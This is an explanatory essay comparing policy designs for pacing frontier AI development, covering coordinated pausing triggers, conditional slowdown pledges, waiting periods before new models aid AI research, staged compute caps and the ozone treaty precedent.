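A trigger can also bind several companies at once. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside organizations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
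4. The developer contains and studies the model, then adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so the participants would have to avoid releasing the weights of frontier models.

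The scheme has four versions, which differ in who can hold a developer to it. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor or obey a law. A shared auditor would make it harder for a company to overlook its own bad results. The auditor could also notify the other companies, which might reduce the antitrust problem because competitors would not have to contact each other directly. By default, though, nobody can punish a company that skips the tests, so a contract or a law would have to set a penalty.

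A joint pause makes honest testing less risky for a company, because a company that fails a test keeps its lead if its rivals pause too. A company that has to pause alone may lose its lead, which gives it a reason to choose easy tests.

However, one mistaken result can stop everyone. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding danger. The chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year is then 64 percent. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but a higher threshold makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. They don't specify where to set the threshold or which models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but those experts may have had very different thresholds in mind.

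OpenAI paused its training after the July 2026 incident, but without such an agreement, nothing required its rivals to do the same. In September Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones. Anthropic's own delay came in November, and Amodei says no incident caused it.

### Promises to slow down if others do

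In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. It is hard to tell when that condition is met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. Companies that waited for full autonomy would start to slow down only after the process they wanted to control had begun. In August, Claude still did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously.

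A promise to slow down if others do may also never take effect. If A promises to go no faster than B, and B promises to go no faster than A, both can keep their promises while going as fast as they can. The promises need a specific speed or date. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss could supply one, but the companies have not agreed on any limits. Each company would also need to know whether the others had slowed down, so a long detection lag would delay both the start of a slowdown and the response to a breach.

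Some critics reject the condition itself. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander disputed it in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies defending it. They disagree partly about whether a company that stops alone would persuade others to stop too or only let them get ahead.

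### Waiting periods

In his November essay, Amodei regards self-improvement as a wide range of activities, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human help. He proposes a rule that avoids having to decide when it begins. The rule would bar a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the essay.

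If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about six generations a year, even if training took no time. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The table adds the time a company needs to build a new generation once its latest model is allowed to help, assuming no progress during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
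|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| No time | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

If a company takes 180 days to build a generation, a 60-day wait reduces its output by less than a quarter, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. If automation cuts the building time to five days, the same wait reduces 73 generations a year to fewer than six. Companies can therefore accept the rule early, while it slows them only a little, and it becomes stricter as research speeds up without anyone having to declare an emergency.

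The ceiling limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves on the last. If every generation doubled the time horizon, a 60-day wait would still allow about six doublings a year, more than twice the current rate. A 14-day wait would allow 26, about nine times the current rate. Companies might also save up improvements and make larger jumps, which would give safety researchers fewer intermediate models to study.

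### How much time a wait would gain

In September Amodei hoped slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but critics calculate that his waiting period would gain much less. Lifland estimates its effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

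| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

These estimates are not independent, because they all depend on the AI Futures Project's modeling. Häggström does a simpler calculation for the 14-day version. If six more generations separate today's models from the point of no return, six waits gain 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, because Häggström assumes that research stops completely during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, researchers continue with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

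Lifland still finds the idea promising. He recommends a longer wait and thinks Anthropic's experiment is useful practice. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would allow at most one or two generations a year.

Häggström objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but is not willing to adopt it alone. BNN Bloomberg sees the shorter, 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei's reluctance is easy to understand if, as he notes, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because a long wait could then lose Anthropic its position. A 14-day wait avoids this danger mainly because it slows Anthropic so little.

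Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the broader assumption that good safeguards and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, but staying in front also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could promote the same practices from second place. If this criticism is right, a few extra weeks of testing would not be enough, even if every company observed the wait.

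### What counts as a new model

A waiting period also needs a clear start and a definition of the models it covers. Companies train a model in stages and save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. If the wait applied only to a finished model, a company could use an almost finished checkpoint without waiting.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting the clock when the developer files a checkpoint's *hash*, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it could go on training it. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage.

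A company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Suppose "significantly greater" means five points on a capability index, and a company releases a series of models that each gain two. If each model is compared with the one before, none has to wait. annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the third model, six points ahead, would have to wait.

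The exemption for safety research is harder to police, because work that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable. An auditor would have to check whether researchers are using the model and what they are doing with it.

A rule that covers only models that advance the frontier may also let followers catch up. The leader has to wait before using its newest model, while a follower can immediately use a model that is below the frontier. Followers might therefore welcome such a rule, although they tend to oppose a freeze that keeps them behind. The leader would have more reason to resist the rule, and a narrower lead could make both the leader and its followers less careful.

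### Limits that tighten in stages

Amodei's September essay outlines a three-step plan. Companies first admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

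Each step is harder to achieve than the last, but Amodei names no date or condition for moving to the next, and says the order is not strict. The plan could therefore stop at the first step, which slows nobody down. Outside evaluators would still make a later limit quicker to introduce, because they could check compliance from the start.

The November essay turns parts of this plan into five principles for a law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to:

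- assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally
- submit to mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders
- admit embedded evaluators
- observe the waiting period
- stop training or deploying models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security

The last principle is a trigger that somebody outside the company could enforce. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a similar approach requiring a company to convince auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under heavy pressure to approve. They might also act too late. Westover compares the approach to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be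 weaker than the driver thought. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but prefers to pace development by capping the computing power that companies use for capability research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the crudest limit and replacing it with more precise ones:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models.
2. Companies resume training but must devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish.
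3. As an alternative to these minimums, companies may use only older models for AI research.
4. Companies must keep the risk they create below a ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe a month.

The minimums would leave at most 5 percent of computing power for capability research. The order suits a government that thinks danger is close, because officials could impose the pause with almost no preparation. But companies would face the heaviest demands at the start, when the evidence and the institutions are weakest. The risk ceiling needs the most preparation, and its example figure is less cautious than it looks, because a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to more than 11 percent in a year.

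Audited reports on how companies use their computing power would be a gentler first stage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with these reports and then capping the share of computing power used for capability research. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that a year would not be enough by itself, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

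*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test rules that divide computing power in fixed proportions. It finds that committing early usually has little downside, which may reassure a government that hesitates to fix these shares before it knows which kinds of safety research will work. The exception is when safety research also advances capability, an overlap that also makes a waiting period hard to police.

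Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international proposal, goes much further. It proposes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies would publish all their AI research, so other countries could see what they are doing and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. The companies would then improve their systems slowly together. Countries that are behind would have a strong reason to join, but the leaders would have to give up their lead. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

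### How governments tightened the ozone treaties

Governments have sometimes turned a weak agreement into a strong one. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but not to cut the use of any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end that consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

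The protocol was designed to be tightened over time. Experts review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can speed up the cuts for everyone, without a new round of ratification, if the chemicals are already on the list. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, financial help. Trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out.

Amodei's proposal would similarly let an agency lengthen the waiting period without a new law. Legislators could go further and make the increases automatic. A 14-day wait that doubled every six months unless the agency objected would reach 112 days after a year and a half. The limit would then tighten even during political deadlock, whereas under the ozone rule deadlock leaves it unchanged. But a published schedule gives companies a reason to rush before each increase, as they might before an announced pause.

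The ozone case was easier in several ways. CFC producers such as DuPont could sell substitutes, but a company that gives up its lead in AI has nothing comparable to sell. The ozone layer can also recover over several decades, so late cuts were still worth making. And governments had time to spend 30 months getting from the convention to the protocol. At METR's doubling time, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about 130-fold in that period.

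Weak agreements do not always grow stronger. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding targets for industrial countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it.

### Comparing the designs

| | Triggers | Waiting periods | Staged limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead time** | Short once someone recognizes the condition, if inspectors and legal powers are ready | Almost none for one company, but a binding rule for all needs a law and auditors | Short for a weak first stage, possibly years for a strict one |
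| **Legitimacy** | Higher if an outsider measures the condition than if the company does | A simple rule that outsiders can understand, though its length is partly arbitrary | Time to consult people and gather evidence between stages, unless the strictest limit comes first |
| **Uptake** | Easy to win while the condition seems remote, hard to keep as it approaches | Easy while progress is slow, harder for a leader when progress is fast | Broad if the first stage asks little, but members may resist later ones |
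| **Way of failing** | The measurement comes too late, or the company rewrites the condition | The wait is too short, or companies find ways around it | The limit never gets past its first stage, or tightens more slowly than AI advances |

Uncertainty about when danger will arrive is most a problem for designs that depend on acting at a single moment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that stopping too early also prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. It favors adjustable limits, such as caps that rise at a controlled rate or variable taxes. Officials must still decide when to adjust them, but they can correct a mistake without starting again.

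Waiting periods and caps on computing power could also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a cap slows development immediately, while a rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research has more lasting benefits. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, but if one proves much easier to adopt, they would push for that one.

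Any of these designs takes time to draft. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to pace AI development soon, because of faster progress or further incidents. Leicht warns that if nobody has worked out a good mechanism by then, policymakers will adopt a flawed one.
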